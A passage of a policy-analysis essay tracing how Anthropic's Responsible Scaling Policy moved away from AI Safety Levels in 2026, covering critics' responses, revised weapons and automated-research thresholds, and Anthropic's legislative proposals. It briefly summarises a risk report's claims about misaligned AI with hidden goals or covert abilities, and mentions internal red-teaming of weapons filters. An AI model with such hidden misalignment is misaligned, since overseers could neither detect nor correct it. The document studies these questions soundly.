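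The first and last reasons are much stronger together. Anthropic's rule of treating a threshold as crossed when the evidence was unclear was workable at ASL-3. At a level whose safeguards nobody could build, the same rule would have required the company to stop work because of a suspicion it could neither confirm nor dismiss.

Even so, these reasons mainly explain why Anthropic stopped promising the higher safeguards, not why it stopped describing them. It could have published a demanding ASL-4 and said that it would need other companies and governments to reach it. The recommendation of security near SL4 comes close to this, but without the ASL number. Anthropic's one-sentence complaint about rigidity is the only reason that directly concerns the levels.

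### What critics thought was lost

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They were most concerned that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report of high risk would not attract as much attention. They also feared that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken those frameworks without adding anything in return.

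They changed their minds partly because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. In the second version, Anthropic had widened its emergency exception to apply if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not follow. They also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought enormous burdens.

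SL4 has been described as what the old policy called ASL-4 security. Stein-Perlman had read ASL-4 as closer to SL5, and Anthropic used SL5 to illustrate how hard the higher levels would be. If well-informed readers could not agree on how strict ASL-4 was, the term gave the public little basis for holding Anthropic to account.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that for outsiders, the main point of the levels was to make Anthropic do what it had agreed to do, even if this proved expensive, or admit that it had not. In his view, a company that needs only an argument it finds convincing can always produce one if the stakes are high enough. He sympathised with Anthropic for not knowing all its red lines in advance, but thought it a bad sign that it could not name any.

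Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the policy's purpose differently. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky saw it as a way to push the company into better safeguards, try out practices, and build agreement about the risks. Karnofsky believed the new version still served those aims, but Mowshowitz did not. They disagree about whether a promise is worth having if its author will probably break it. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on one point that matters for the public, because a newspaper can easily report that a company released a model without its promised ASL-4 safeguards but would struggle to report that a company's argument was not strong enough.

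Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told a reporter that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself because keeping it was no longer in the company's interest. She called the announcement a strategic signal that Anthropic was open for business. The evidence for this motive is mixed, since Anthropic kept its costly existing safeguards. Her claim also fits awkwardly with her worry in 2025 that officials would mistake borrowed safety terms for real assurance. If the higher levels were a veneer, removing them took away something that could mislead officials.

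Williams and Freund list six changes and discuss about a dozen arguments for and against, but they do not use the biosafety comparison in their analysis. TIME's headline, which Mowshowitz endorsed, was about a dropped safety pledge.

### The vocabulary after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the policy did not cover, which partly addressed its critics' concerns. It later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The appendix on ASLs is unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

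Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. These numbers indicate the level of danger, while ASL numbers indicate the level of protection. A higher CB number does not necessarily bring a higher ASL number, since Anthropic plans ASL-3 protections, or something at least as strong, for both thresholds.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold to track the danger better, in its view. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the May wording, a model must replace the scarce expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only match COVID-19 in its consequences. Two weeks later, in its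 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the February wording, unless the help did not extend to making weapons far worse than COVID-19.

The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. Anthropic now counts it as crossed if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, the doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met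 if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two Anthropic documents dated a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 10 November, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

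An ASL graded either a model or a set of safeguards, so it could not have expressed that a company had crossed the automated research threshold when no single model had. The policy still doesn't handle this case clearly. It requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If only the company as a whole has crossed it, Anthropic could argue that a review is not yet required.

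METR, an outside group whose team devised responsible scaling policies in 2023, nonetheless examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded in early November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's own test uses a different baseline, the pace expected without AI's help, but METR's finding points in the same direction. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

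The press explained the threshold without using a level. The Romanian site Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* described it as a doubling of the normal pace of development and added that the finding did not mean AI could already improve itself unaided. That explanation was better than most reporters' accounts of "level 3" in 2025. Investors also got the news in a prospectus, which they had more reason to trust than a voluntary policy because securities law penalizes material misstatements in a prospectus.

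Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long example of a strong argument. Its section on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. A specialist can dispute any single claim, which is an advantage over a grade. But the headings describe risk in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", the kind of wording Campos objected to in 2023, and a minister could not repeat the argument in a sentence.

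For future protections, Anthropic now relies on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. One goal was to find ways past its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal is more concrete than anything Anthropic published about ASL-4, but it is tied to a date, whereas future ASLs were tied to what a model could do. If abilities arrive sooner than expected, the roadmap does not by itself hold anything back. Anthropic also grades its own progress.

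### Proposals for law without levels

Anthropic also asked for stronger laws in 2026. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that AI safety advocates had settled for transparency laws because few policymakers would accept more, and that he now considered such laws insufficient. The accompanying framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that a government agency could block risky models, and that Anthropic wanted a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), testing would be mandatory for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

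These duties concern four named dangers and a set of documents. None depends on a model's AI Safety Level, so Anthropic did not propose its own scale to Congress even when it asked for binding rules.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted. The Bulgarian article *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души* reports that the bill would let the government act against a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The figures match California's. This trigger is based on the amount of harm, and it would leave much open to dispute because it is hard to show that a catastrophe is imminent before it happens. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI.

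Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposals in detail. Companies would assess a new model when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and regulators could block it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic's own wait was 14 days, which Amodei admitted was far shorter.

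The fifth principle is the closest to the original policy. A qualified government agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety, as in the if-then commitment of 2023. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds, and Diario TI reports no numbered levels. He now wants an outside standard-setter, as Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested in 2019, but without the levels.

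Dario Amodei's comparisons have changed too. He begins the essay by recalling that he started out as a biologist, but when he explains why the rules should be compulsory, he points to medicines and, as in his 2023 Senate testimony, to aviation. Airlines, drug companies and banks all answer to inspectors with legal powers, whereas a laboratory may not. That makes them better models for someone who now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

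Few critics have fully welcomed the plan. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a reluctant company could not game. He sees Anthropic's separate compliance document for California's law as a sign that the company will write one version for the law and another for real use. His worry applies especially to strong arguments, because an inspector can check a list of controls much more easily than a chain of reasoning.

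### Two explanations of the retreat

One explanation is that Anthropic no longer needed the public health precedent of biosafety levels to justify publishing a framework. By 2026 eleven other companies had published frameworks, and California and New York had made them compulsory. This would fit the pattern in sustainability reporting, where analogy did most to win acceptance at the start.

The timing fits only loosely, because the name disappeared from the policy in October 2024, before any state had passed such a law, and the levels lasted another sixteen months. Anthropic also did not mention winning acceptance through a familiar model when it listed the policy's aims. The listed aim that most depended on persuading outsiders was wider agreement about AI's risks, and Anthropic wrote that this had largely failed. If the name was meant to help build that agreement, Anthropic removed it before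 the agreement was reached.

The other explanation is that Anthropic's scale created expectations the policy could not meet. Readers who see levels 1 to 3 expect a level 4, especially when the biosafety scale that inspired it has one and laboratories operate at that level. Anthropic named ASL-4 in 2023 but never settled its safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Vaniver correctly expected problems at the upper levels, although Anthropic gave up on ASL-4 before its models were capable enough to require it.

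This second account has much more evidence behind it, including Anthropic's own, but it mostly concerns the promise rather than the names of the levels. OpenAI gives its grades plain names, and it was also rewriting its framework by August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the grade at which it had promised to halt development. Any developer that ties its next model to safeguards nobody has yet built will face the same difficulty, whatever it calls the grades.
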